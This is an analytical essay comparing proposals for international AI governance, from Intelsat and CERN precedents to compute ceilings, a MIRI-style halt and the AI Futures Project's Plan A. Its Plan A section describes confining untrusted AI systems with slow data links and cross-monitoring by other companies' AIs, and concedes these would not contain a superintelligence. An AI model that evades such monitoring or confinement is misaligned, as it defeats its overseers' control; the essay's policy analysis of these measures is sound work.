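The American government committed to a global satellite system in 1961, when the Soviet Union was ahead in the space race. It wanted to achieve a quick success, gain influence in developing countries and prevent a private monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, whose system would have served mainly rich countries. In August 1962 Congress authorized a new company, Comsat, to build the system with other nations. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed an interim treaty. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, says the countries reached agreement quickly partly because there were few negotiators and partly because they left the hardest questions for later.

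The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), the British edition of the treaty, sets out the terms. Comsat, which cast the United States' votes, started with 61% of the total. All later members together could receive at most 17%, so Comsat's share could never fall below about 50.6% (83% of 61%).

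For 14 kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and launches, the votes in favour had to exceed those of the largest member, the United States, by at least 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the United States also needed some European votes. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the margin for certain decisions fell to 8.5 points, which those three countries could supply. European governments could delay these decisions but could not block them if the other three sided with the United States.

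This formula would fix MacAskill's draft, because a rule that requires the American votes plus a fixed number from other countries works however the project counts its total. The formula may also have encouraged compromise, since Intelsat's members took most decisions unanimously. They launched their first satellite in April 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time for the moon landing.

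The United States had promised to renegotiate the terms in return for early control. The interim treaty set January 1970 as the target for permanent terms, but these took effect only in February 1973. The permanent terms, reprinted in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), limited each member to 40% of the votes and ended Comsat's contract to manage the system after six years.

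MacAskill's proposal copies this feature too. Members would agree on permanent terms within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But the allies of the 1960s could wait because they expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. AGI might make the American lead grow, and Forethought has itself suggested that the first project to build it could become a de facto world government. Allies who postpone their main demands until after AGI may have no bargaining power left.

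Intelsat never restricted rival systems as strictly as an AI monopoly would need to. Under the 1971 terms, a member that wanted to build a separate international system had to consult the other members about technical compatibility and economic harm, but the others could only make recommendations. The rules did not apply to systems built solely for national security. An AI treaty with the same exemption would let military laboratories exceed the capability ceiling.

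The near-monopoly lasted a little over a decade. A Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed small, and the serious competition came from members' own satellites, domestic ones in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. The United States, which had created the monopoly, then turned against it when Reagan (1984), in *Memorandum on International Communications Satellite Systems*, determined that separate international systems were "required in the national interest". Fibre-optic cables took over much of the telephone traffic on the busiest routes.

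By the 1990s Intelsat owed much of its remaining strength to its privileges. The White House's *Towards Competition in International Satellite Services*, a paper from that decade, lists Intelsat's orbital slots and tax exemption among these, but treats the power of national telephone monopolies as more important, because most of them represented their countries in Intelsat and could keep its rivals out. The members privatised the organisation in 2001, and SES, a Luxembourg satellite company, completed its purchase of what remained in July 2025 (SES 2025).

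This history supports MacAskill's claim that the United States will share control of a strategic technology when it gains by doing so. It is weaker evidence that a monopoly can last. Intelsat's members gave up their monopoly after competition had become cheap and the Cold War had ended, and no great harm followed. An AI monopoly would have to last while the cost of competing fell in the same way and the danger remained. Ten years may be enough for MacAskill, who asks only for "at least a short-term monopoly", but *A Narrow Path* proposes preventing superintelligence for 20 years.

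### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield, then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed a similar coalition in September 2024. His "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" would include Taiwan, several European countries, and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, OpenAI and Anthropic. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and get tiered access, with the United States first. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

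The partnership would grow in five phases. In the first, governments would agree on a pilot project and promise to buy the next generation of AI chips, because other customers would already have ordered the current generation. In the second, the partnership would build a computing cluster and train one frontier model, with thorough risk assessments and enough security to resist spying by other states. If that went well, the third phase would begin, and members would pay for a larger cluster and a stronger model every one to two years, deciding each time whether to continue. Private and national projects would join in the fourth phase. In the fifth, the partnership would reach agreements with rival states and might accept inspections.

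In the fourth phase, Belfield would create the monopoly through chip sales rather than a ban. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, or for a time only to the partnership. Other developers could buy them once the partnership had moved on to the next generation. This is simpler to enforce than a ban because only a handful of companies make the chips and nobody has to prove in court what a model can do.

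Belfield's plan would not enforce a ceiling, however. Private developers would receive each generation of chips later than the partnership, and could then lawfully train the kind of model it had trained a year or two before. They could also catch up by using more of the old chips or better algorithms. Belfield accepts that his plans would be much less attractive if large algorithmic improvements made compute less important. The partnership could continue to AGI. Its members would have to show that a system was safe before deploying it, but the plan does not limit what they may train.

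The allies would have even less formal power than in MacAskill's plan. Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions and only notify or consult the allies, because it would not accept being outvoted. They could still threaten to leave and withdraw their money, talent and chipmaking equipment. That threat would be strongest early on, before the United States has all the chips it needs.

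Belfield ranks the partnership above a private or purely American project for legitimacy, safety and the chance of keeping peace, second for security, and last for feasibility. MacAskill defends his own plan mainly as feasible, but he is comparing it with a global project, which Belfield does not rank.

### Leaving China out

Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable". Rival states have worked together at CERN and on the International Space Station, but those projects have little military use, while frontier AI may be a vital strategic asset. A Chinese partner would also have many chances to steal models and methods. Even in the fifth phase, he would offer China information and perhaps inspections, but not membership.

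He thinks China would still have less to fear from a coalition than from the United States alone. An American president could not easily plan a surprise attack with AI if several governments and companies had to cooperate. A joint project would also have to tell its members when it was about to train a model and how risky the model was, and it could share some of that information with China.

The risk of theft is real, but allies pose it too. Belfield himself notes that Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen. The objection is also much stronger against a project exempt from the ceiling, because it would hold more powerful models than any elsewhere. A project bound by the ceiling would have less worth stealing, although its methods could still help someone who wanted to break it.

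Excluding China limits how long the coalition can pause. A monopoly without China would end the race between OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the race with Chinese developers, who Amodei estimates are at most six to twelve months behind. Larger training runs might add one or two years to that lead, so the coalition could pause for about three years at best before losing it. It would have less time if Chinese developers stole its models or found better algorithms. A ceiling meant to last longer needs China's consent. MacAskill at least invites China to join or to stay in good standing, though China may not want to be a junior shareholder in an American monopoly.

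### Restricting only the most dangerous capabilities

A ban on all frontier development outside the project would stop people from building helpful advanced AI. MacAskill proposes a narrower monopoly in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a companion note that criticises earlier proposals, including his own. Only the project could train models that are both above the compute threshold and trained for a dangerous ability. Such abilities include making engineered pathogens, but he worries most about AI research and chip design. He thinks progress becomes explosive only once AI can fully automate AI research, which could turn a system people can control into a superintelligence before they have time to react.

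He describes two ways to write the rule. Companies could apply for permission to train above the threshold, and get it if the project trusted them and they accepted oversight. This is roughly the rule in his draft treaty. Or large training runs could be legal by default, and illegal only if they produced a model that meaningfully improved the automation of AI research. He calls the permit system more restrictive and the second option riskier.

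Either way, governments would use grants, prizes and advance purchases to encourage AI that helps people cope with rapid change, for example by forecasting events, analysing policies or finding agreements that benefit both sides. MacAskill calls such abilities "artificial wisdom". Some of them, such as finding mutually beneficial treaties, would help the United States even if a rival like China had them. Funding this work would give companies less reason to oppose the monopoly and other countries less reason to race.

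AI research is hard to separate from everything else that a capable model does. MacAskill argues in the note that the law need not be precise, since legislators ban financial fraud without listing every form it can take. Only a few companies could afford such large training runs, so inspectors could audit each model several times during training or even work inside the company. He also thinks these companies would have little reason to cheat, because they could make large profits from other kinds of AI and would risk losing the right to train models at all.

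That last claim looks doubtful in late 2026. A company like Anthropic, where AI already does much of the work, gains a great deal from every improvement in its models' research skills, and much of what makes a model good at ordinary programming also makes it good at building other models. Depending on how strictly the rule is read, it would forbid either the industry's best-selling products or very little. MacAskill recognises a related danger, that someone could give a permitted model the forbidden abilities with a little more training.

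Still, the rule directly limits the ability that matters most for human control, which a compute cap limits only indirectly. MacAskill would apply the rule to outsiders and let the project go on to automate AI research. If the rule also applied to the project, this would make it a bound project with a ceiling near human level.

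## The case for a shared laboratory without a monopoly

MAGIC and MacAskill's coalition both depend on stopping everyone else. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, leads its field without a monopoly, and many people who want governments to build AI together would copy that arrangement. Their shared laboratory would work alongside the companies. It could not enforce a capability ceiling because it would have no power over them, but it might make one easier to agree on and to check.

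### How CERN works

Twelve European states signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, and it took effect the next year. According to Chatham House, a British think tank, leading scientists such as Niels Bohr had lobbied for a joint laboratory to help rebuild European science after the war. About two dozen member states now fund CERN, roughly in proportion to their national income. Each sends two delegates to the governing council, one for the government and one for its scientists, but casts a single vote, so Germany, which pays the most, has the same voting power as Bulgaria. A simple majority decides most questions. In MacAskill's project, by contrast, the United States would hold 52% of the votes.

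CERN's convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them available. This helps explain why CERN never needed to forbid rival accelerators. A rival machine threatens nobody, and if American physicists discover a particle first, Europeans lose some prestige but can still read the results. Rivals also check one another's work. When CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in July 2012, teams at Fermilab, near Chicago, had just reported weaker signs of it from their own collider. Colliders are also so expensive that there are few competitors anyway. Chatham House notes that more than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked on CERN's largest collider over a decade.

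Frontier AI is as expensive as CERN's research, but otherwise the comparison is poor. A rival's AI model may be dangerous, companies can sell it, and armies can use it. A published training method can help someone break a capability ceiling. A joint AI laboratory could safely copy CERN's funding and voting rules, but it would have to consider carefully whether to publish everything.

### Several plans under one name

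MAGIC invokes CERN to describe a monopoly, but other plans that invoke CERN would not start with one. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European laboratory that would build general-purpose AI in competition with the companies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for a wider group of middle powers. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, would start without a ban but gradually merge frontier development into one leading project. Chatham House discusses a safety consortium that would study and test AI and leave frontier models to others.

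| Plan | Members | Builds frontier models | Bans rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | States that join the ban | Yes | Yes |
| Brundage | United States and allies first, in the end everyone | Yes, well beyond human level | Not at first, perhaps later |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | European states and close partners | Yes | No |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Middle powers | Yes | No |
| Safety consortium | Any interested states | No | No |

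### Two laboratories that would compete

Petropoulos and colleagues wrote their plan for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The laboratory would specialise in AI that users such as hospitals and manufacturers can trust. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside teams, as at DARPA, the American defence research agency, while in-house staff would do the work that needs tight security. The first members would be European states and partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. The member states would keep final control, advised by two independent expert boards, one on the laboratory's mission and one on scaling and deployment. The first three years would cost €30–35 billion.

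The best argument for this plan is scientific. Petropoulos and colleagues call making advanced AI safe "uncharted scientific territory" and cite OpenAI's admission that current safety techniques "won't scale" to much more powerful systems. A company has to fit its research around its next product, while a public laboratory could spend years on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, even if it produced nothing marketable. Developers will have to rely on this kind of research to meet any safety condition for relaxing a capability ceiling.

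Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes Yoshua Bengio, make a mainly political argument. They write for "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing power but too little of either to keep up alone. By their figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Bridge powers that buy American or Chinese AI depend on suppliers that can cut them off or copy their data, while those that refuse to buy it fall behind. They argue that freely downloadable models won't solve this problem, because governments will probably block the release of the strongest ones on security grounds.

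Their solution relies on members splitting the cost of training a model, which is the same whether one country uses it or twenty, while the cost of running it rises with every user. Abecassis and colleagues expect the leading training run to cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025. If costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year, as they assume, a run in 2030 would cost about $38 billion. MacAskill expects $1 trillion by about then. If he is closer, pooling money will not be enough, and the partnership would have to rely on its other plan, betting on new algorithms that need less compute.

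They also hope to bring researchers home. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or now work in a country other than the United States or China. That figure includes a Canadian who has spent twenty years in California, so it probably overstates how many would move.

Such a partnership would help a ceiling mainly by letting more governments take an informed part in the negotiations. A government with its own frontier engineers can judge whether a company's account of its model is plausible. It would also have something to bargain with, and Abecassis and colleagues hope it could prevent the United States or China from setting the rules alone. But it might not use that influence to support a ceiling. The partnership's stated aims include economic growth and stronger military capabilities, and a country that had just paid billions to reach the frontier might resist a limit that reduced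 the value of that investment.

### Europe's first step

European officials have moved gradually towards a joint laboratory. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for a "CERN for AI" in 2024. In October 2025 her deputy, Henna Virkkunen, announced EU-wide competitions to develop frontier models (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*). In July 2026 the EU invited bids for shared computing centres (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026).

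On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. They will pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes it as a non-profit and reports private commitments of €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. The initial funding is about a thirtieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues asked for.

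Telecompaper adds that EFAI will work on frontier models, to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese providers. Its computing power looks too small to do this in the usual way. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news summary, gives a figure of 100 million GPU-hours a year, which equals about 11,400 AI chips running day and night. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a reasonable rate for Nvidia's H100 during training. A year's work then comes to

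10^8 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 operations = 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP

This is about seven times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022, and newer chips might double or triple it. EFAI could use a year's compute on one model and still stay under MacAskill's limit of 10^27 FLOP for outsiders, although it would exceed MAGIC's cap of 10^24 by a factor of more than a hundred. Le Fil IA reports that EFAI will study new architectures, such as models of the physical world, which would make sense for a laboratory that cannot compete on size.

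### Brundage's gradual merger

Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, published his plan in late 2024 for a coalition of companies and countries that grows in small steps. For example, one company might give the common project 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3%, so that nobody takes a large risk at once. Members could also make promises that bind them only once enough others have signed. The project could therefore begin without a treaty, unlike MAGIC.

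The coalition would first develop chips and data centres secure against the most capable thieves. It would then pool safety research, let companies probe one another's models for weaknesses, and agree on milestones and on how much risk to accept. After that, it would combine the members' compute and secret methods to take AI "well beyond human levels of intelligence", and distribute the benefits worldwide, partly through weaker versions of the models.

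Brundage argues on practical grounds that the best security engineer and the best safety engineer each help only one company today, which may not be the one with the most capable model. He also wants the project to get so far ahead that a careless rival could not catch up even by ignoring safety. MacAskill defends the monopoly he proposes in much the same way, but Brundage hopes to build the lead mainly by attracting members. He leaves open whether competing with the project would eventually be illegal.

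If safety research fell behind, Brundage writes, the project could use its lead to slow down for a while, but the strength of the companies and countries outside it would limit how long. He doesn't think the project alone is enough to solve that problem. He also expects progress to speed up once the members pool their compute, because each company probably knows tricks that the others have missed.

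The full plan is incompatible with a ceiling near human level, because its purpose is to build AI far beyond that level. But its early stages would support one. Secure data centres would protect the weights of models at the ceiling. Brundage suggests location trackers and tamper-proof identity numbers for chips, which would help inspectors find hidden computers. The milestones that members negotiated could serve as conditions for relaxing the ceiling. Governments that want a ceiling could take all these steps without going on to the merger.

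### A consortium for safety research

The safety consortium described by Chatham House would produce things that companies have little reason to pay for, such as common benchmarks and auditing tools. It would also negotiate access to many companies' models so that researchers could compare them. It would not try to reach the frontier itself. Its supporters hope it would attract people who prefer public work to commercial work.

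A consortium like this could make perplexity scores comparable between companies. It could keep a secret text, run every model on it, and divide each model's total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 8 on a 20-character phrase, which the first splits into four tokens and the second into eight. The second looks better per token, with a loss of 1 instead of 2, but both have a loss of 0.4 per character. The consortium would still need capability tests to measure what models gain from reinforcement learning.

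A shared laboratory could also supply evidence on whether the parties had met a condition for raising the limit. A consortium that builds no frontier models would gain less from a higher limit than the agency in Miotti's draft treaty would, and its staff would come from many countries, which should make its findings easier for rival governments to accept. Over time it would train people who could work as inspectors.

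All of this depends on access to the most capable systems. Chatham House observes that the consortium would probably not control them, so it would rely on companies to share them, and doubts that voluntary promises will mean much without legal requirements. Companies also worry that outside testers might need copies of their models, which could leak. Some of the best safety research may need to happen next to the engineers who build the models. The large companies could also use their money and expertise to influence a consortium that depended on them.

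A ceiling makes the access problem harder, because a company near the limit has a reason to hand over a weakened model or no model at all. The consortium could report its suspicions, but it could not search a data centre or test a covert project it did not know about. Another body would need those powers, which is why some supporters of a ceiling would set up an inspectorate first and treat a laboratory as optional.

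### One more developer in the race

One objection to a shared laboratory that does build frontier models is that there are already too many frontier developers. Abecassis and colleagues want their proposed laboratory to "track or even surpass the AI frontier". If it succeeded, a company like Anthropic considering a six-week pause would have one more rival close behind it, and the governments funding that rival would be reluctant to let it fail.

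They suggest that the partnership could instead start a race to the top. Many researchers dislike the companies' secrecy, so a responsible public laboratory could hire some of the best of them, and companies would have to behave better to keep the rest. The precedents are mixed. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to put humanity ahead of profit, and former employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to develop AI more safely. Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, and competitors adopted similar ones. But both organisations also became leaders in the race they had worried about. A public laboratory would have no shareholders, but its member states would expect it to deliver economic growth and military strength, and that pressure could be just as strong.

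A better reply is that the objection is much weaker once an enforced ceiling exists, because a newcomer could climb only as far as the limit, where the leaders would already be. Von der Leyen called for pacing frontier AI in September 2026, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026), and less than three months later the Commission helped to launch EFAI. The two policies are compatible if there is a ceiling, because Europe could catch up while American and Chinese developers stood still. This might give middle powers a selfish reason to support a ceiling. Without one, the new laboratory would add to the pressure. Its founders could reduce that risk by writing a limit into its charter, for example a promise never to train a model stronger than the best one already in use elsewhere. Members would still get most of the independence they want, but they would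 have to give up hope of taking the lead.

Such a promise would not cover research on methods, where a small laboratory can weaken a ceiling as much as a large one. If EFAI published an architecture that reached the same capability with a tenth of the compute, every compute cap would in effect become ten times looser. CERN's rule of publishing everything is therefore a poor fit for this research. A shared laboratory could publish its tests and most of its safety results freely, and have reviewers check anything that makes training more efficient before publication.

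## The case for a ceiling without a joint project

States can enforce a capability ceiling without building a laboratory. Researchers at MIRI want a limit that binds everyone because they think nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely. The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, would let dozens of companies advance together under a shared limit because it opposes both a monopoly on advanced AI and a race to build it. The two groups disagree about how high the limit should be and whether researchers should publish their work.

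### A halt that exempts nobody

A joint laboratory would end the race between developers, but its staff would know no more about aligning a superintelligence than the companies do now. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) therefore prefer a halt, which they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They point out that the nuclear industry guards against risks far smaller than the 10% chance of human extinction that many experts attribute to AI. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence until researchers have solved the main alignment problems, which could take decades. An executive council, initially made up of those two countries, would govern the coalition.

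Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is the same as MAGIC's cap, but no laboratory would be exempt. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two freely downloadable models, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Developers could not repeat such runs, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and they think setting it too high would do enormous harm.

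The coalition would enforce the limit through chips, which are expensive and specialised, and which a frontier developer needs by the thousand. Intelligence and police agencies would look for existing chips with the help of sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Inspectors would follow new ones from the factory. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together, a cluster that cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, as in the estimate for EFAI, a run at the limit would take such a cluster

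10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.6 × 10^8 seconds

or about five years. Its owner could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days without telling anyone, but could hardly reach the forbidden range.

Better algorithms would soon make this calculation out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, the same small cluster could match the five-year run in 67 days. A single discovery can also match years of ordinary progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, or nearly two years' worth.

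So the coalition would restrict research too, although Scher and colleagues admit that this is normally a bad idea. The ban would cover work that makes general AI more capable, and work that undermines inspections, such as methods for spreading one training run over many small sites. Narrow applications like self-driving cars would remain legal. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also examine the permitted training runs, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had broken the research ban.

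*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which examines how such checks might work, notes that researchers need compute to test their ideas and that experts who can advance the frontier are rare. It also predicts that AI will take over much of the research. Inspectors could monitor the chips those AI systems need, but the scarcity of human experts would no longer be a protection once anyone with enough chips could run a thousand AI researchers.

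Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would lose useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous for freedom, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence.

### A global project at the end of the halt

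*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most plans to limit AI treat the limits as temporary, because broad restrictions also hold back AI's benefits. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for relaxing them. Researchers should have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, and experts should agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments should have strong controls on misuse and theft. The last condition is that states have created a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously.

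This reverses the order in MAGIC, whose staff would build stronger models to find out how to make them safe. Scher and colleagues would have states set up the project only once researchers have largely answered that question, which avoids the dilemma of the exempt laboratory. They do not say whether the project would be the only one allowed.

The drawback is that nobody could study models stronger than those that already exist, perhaps for decades. This is a worry mainly because, as Pachocki observes, alignment research has advanced together with capability. A related objection is that a short pause would be enough, because early AGI systems could do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that the first such systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that stronger ones may be too dangerous to use for it. That is a good reason not to rely on automated research,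 but it doesn't show that human researchers will make progress with the models they have.

States would also reach the end of the halt without an institution ready to take over. They would have to negotiate a joint project's site, votes and security just when everyone was most eager to restart. States could settle these questions early if a project bound by the ceiling operated throughout the halt, and this seems to be the best reason to add one to the agreement.

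Timing is a more urgent difficulty. The draft dates from November 2025, and Scher and colleagues said that it would probably work if governments adopted it soon. They wanted development to stop before anyone trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, or one that could automate much of AI research. If such a model already existed, governments would have to control inference, the running of trained models, as well as training. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that inspectors would then have to search for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or verify that chips ran only approved models. Even small clusters would need monitoring if they could run a dangerous model, so governments might have to drop the 16-chip allowance.

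AI already does a good part of Anthropic's research, so an agreement signed in 2027 would probably have to be more intrusive than the one Scher and colleagues drafted.

### Inspectors before laboratories

Some campaigners for "red lines", meaning agreed bans on the most dangerous kinds of AI, see a joint laboratory such as a CERN for AI as a distraction, because they think the world lacks enforcement more than it lacks research. They argue that a new public laboratory would probably trail the companies by two or three generations of models and leave their behaviour unchanged. A centre for safety research would produce findings that nobody had to act on. Merging all the leading companies during a pause would help, but it is the least likely version, since rival chief executives would resist it. They conclude that people who want governments to stop dangerous development should ask for that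 directly.

These campaigners would begin with a treaty that sets red lines and then create an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They argue that governments can agree on a principle before experts have worked out every threshold. The European Union passed its AI Act before it set up its AI Office, and states tightened the controls in the Montreal Protocol over many years. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have also called for a body like the IAEA, and Amodei has called for red lines with enforcement.

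The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the nuclear precedent does not fit the proposed order. It still supports the case for a ceiling without a joint project, because the American plan of 1946 for international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities failed and states eventually accepted inspection of national programmes instead. But inspection can detect violations without stopping them. Inspectors found that North Korea was breaking the rules long before it left the treaty in 2003, and it still tested a bomb in 2006.

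An inspectorate can report that someone has exceeded the ceiling, but it does not produce the research that would justify changing it. Companies would also still race one another up to the ceiling, and each would have a reason to test how strictly inspectors interpret the rules. A shared laboratory could help with both problems. The campaigners' objection is therefore mainly about what governments should do first and how they should use scarce political attention. It is persuasive if governments have only a few years to act.

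### One rising limit for many developers

The other route to a ceiling without a joint project keeps the companies and makes them advance together. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes this route as a year-by-year story. The story is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, but humanity delays it until 2040.

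Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the deal works. The two countries do not trust each other, so each must be able to see that the other is complying. They take joint control of the supply of new chips and search for the old ones, finding 98.5% of them by the scenario's estimate. They then move the chips to declared sites, where each side's auditors can check what the other is running. According to an interview with Kokotajlo published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the equipment for these checks would cost several billion dollars at first and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

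The plan would begin with proof that chips are running only approved models, and add the harder task of checking training later (Lui, 2026, *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*). Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would then resume training at the declared sites under a capability ceiling, which the two governments would raise at the same time and by the same amount. Other countries would follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

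In the scenario, AI capabilities stop rising in 2035, at the level of the best human experts, and start rising again in 2040, according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). This ceiling is much higher than MIRI's. Kokotajlo imagines a billion such systems thinking at a hundred times human speed. Rodriguez and Cox report that in the scenario the economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Systems like these could do AI research without people, so the pause would begin at a level where human control already depends on the systems' cooperation.

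Plan A accepts this so that AI systems can do most of the alignment research. Until people can trust the models, safety would depend on confinement. Data centres would have connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor the models for suspicious behaviour. Astral Codex Ten concedes that none of this would contain a superintelligence. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he still sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A, and that the pause could continue if alignment remained unsolved in 2040.

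Astral Codex Ten argues against pausing sooner or for longer, mainly because agreements between rivals decay. By the post's count, the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A long delay would also give a covert project time to use the missing 1.5% of chips, though the scenario's estimate is that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, would prepare for a long pause that governments could cut short, because they think five years might not be enough to solve alignment.

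### Why publish everything?

In the interview, Kokotajlo calls a monopoly or oligopoly on AI "terrible" because it would leave a few executives, or one president, in command of an army of geniuses. To prevent this, Plan A would require developers to publish almost everything about how they train their models, though customers' conversations would stay private. Companies that had fallen behind could use the leaders' methods to catch up, and the ceiling would stop anyone from pulling ahead again. Outsiders could see whether a developer was taking risks and what values it was putting into its models. Safety researchers everywhere could build on one another's work.

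Compute would keep growing under the deal, so a collapse could start a faster race than the one the deal had prevented. Kokotajlo estimates that developers might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. The scenario's governments therefore set up "mutually assured compute destruction", under which the data centres built since the agreement would be destroyed if it broke down. This would return everyone roughly to where they had started.

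Plan A and the MIRI draft disagree most sharply about publication. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post objected that freely communicating researchers will probably discover, and publish, an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that limits on giant data centres would then be useless. The commenter would restrict the most advanced knowledge to people with security clearance and let American and Chinese officials work in each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would still know such an algorithm if it appeared, and each could run superintelligent systems without the other's knowledge.

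A ban on publication would usefully keep the algorithm from terrorists and small companies, but not from the two parties most able to use it. Plan A would try to slow algorithmic progress by steering developers to get most of their improvements from larger computers, which inspectors can count. That seems unlikely to work if dozens of companies published every trick they found. Kokotajlo has the better argument on public understanding, since people can't judge a developer's safety claims if the evidence is secret. The MIRI draft is more convincing on the narrower question of how long a compute limit would last.

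Gan's paper tests the pause itself with a mathematical model. A country that cheats late in a pause has more compute than it would have had earlier, so it catches up faster and its rival has less time to react. In Gan's example, a country that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but only 5.74 months if it cheats two years into the pause. With less warning, deterring cheating requires more monitoring. After 18.9 months, the monitoring would cost more than cooperation is worth to one of the countries. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last 31.8 months, a little over half of Plan A's five years.

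The numbers are illustrative, and Gan assumes that a country that discovers cheating restarts its own development. Under Plan A, that country could also have the new data centres destroyed. That threat would remove much of the extra compute that late cheating depends on, if governments were willing to carry it out.

### Who decides what is allowed

Governments would have to make many decisions under a rising limit, and the scenario is vague about how. In its 2031, for example, governments argue over continual learning, which lets a model keep learning while people use it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) criticises the rule for settling such disputes, which bans a practice if a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. Treaties normally replace contests of strength with a procedure, as the World Trade Organization's rules on disputes do. This treaty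 would keep the contest and raise the stakes, since each side could wreck a large part of the other's economy.

The critic adds that a country might use that power for other purposes. China might gain from destroying everyone's AI chips if its economy depended on them less than America's did. An unstable leader might also set off the destruction for no good reason. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether missiles are in the air, whereas countries would have to judge whether an AI project was dangerous from the opinions of experts, who often disagree.

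One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still preferred its choice, but would adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one. The author argued that even without fixed rules, transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the spirit of the arrangement resembled the American and Soviet alliance in the Second World War. Officials would stay in constant contact and plan together, rather than sign a document and go home as they would with a normal treaty.

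That is a fair defence of Plan A against having no deal, but a government has to decide whether to sign before it knows how disputes will end. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* says that a shared fear of AI does not answer questions such as who sets the capability thresholds. The wartime comparison also has a weakness, because the allies had an enemy whose defeat would end the need to agree.

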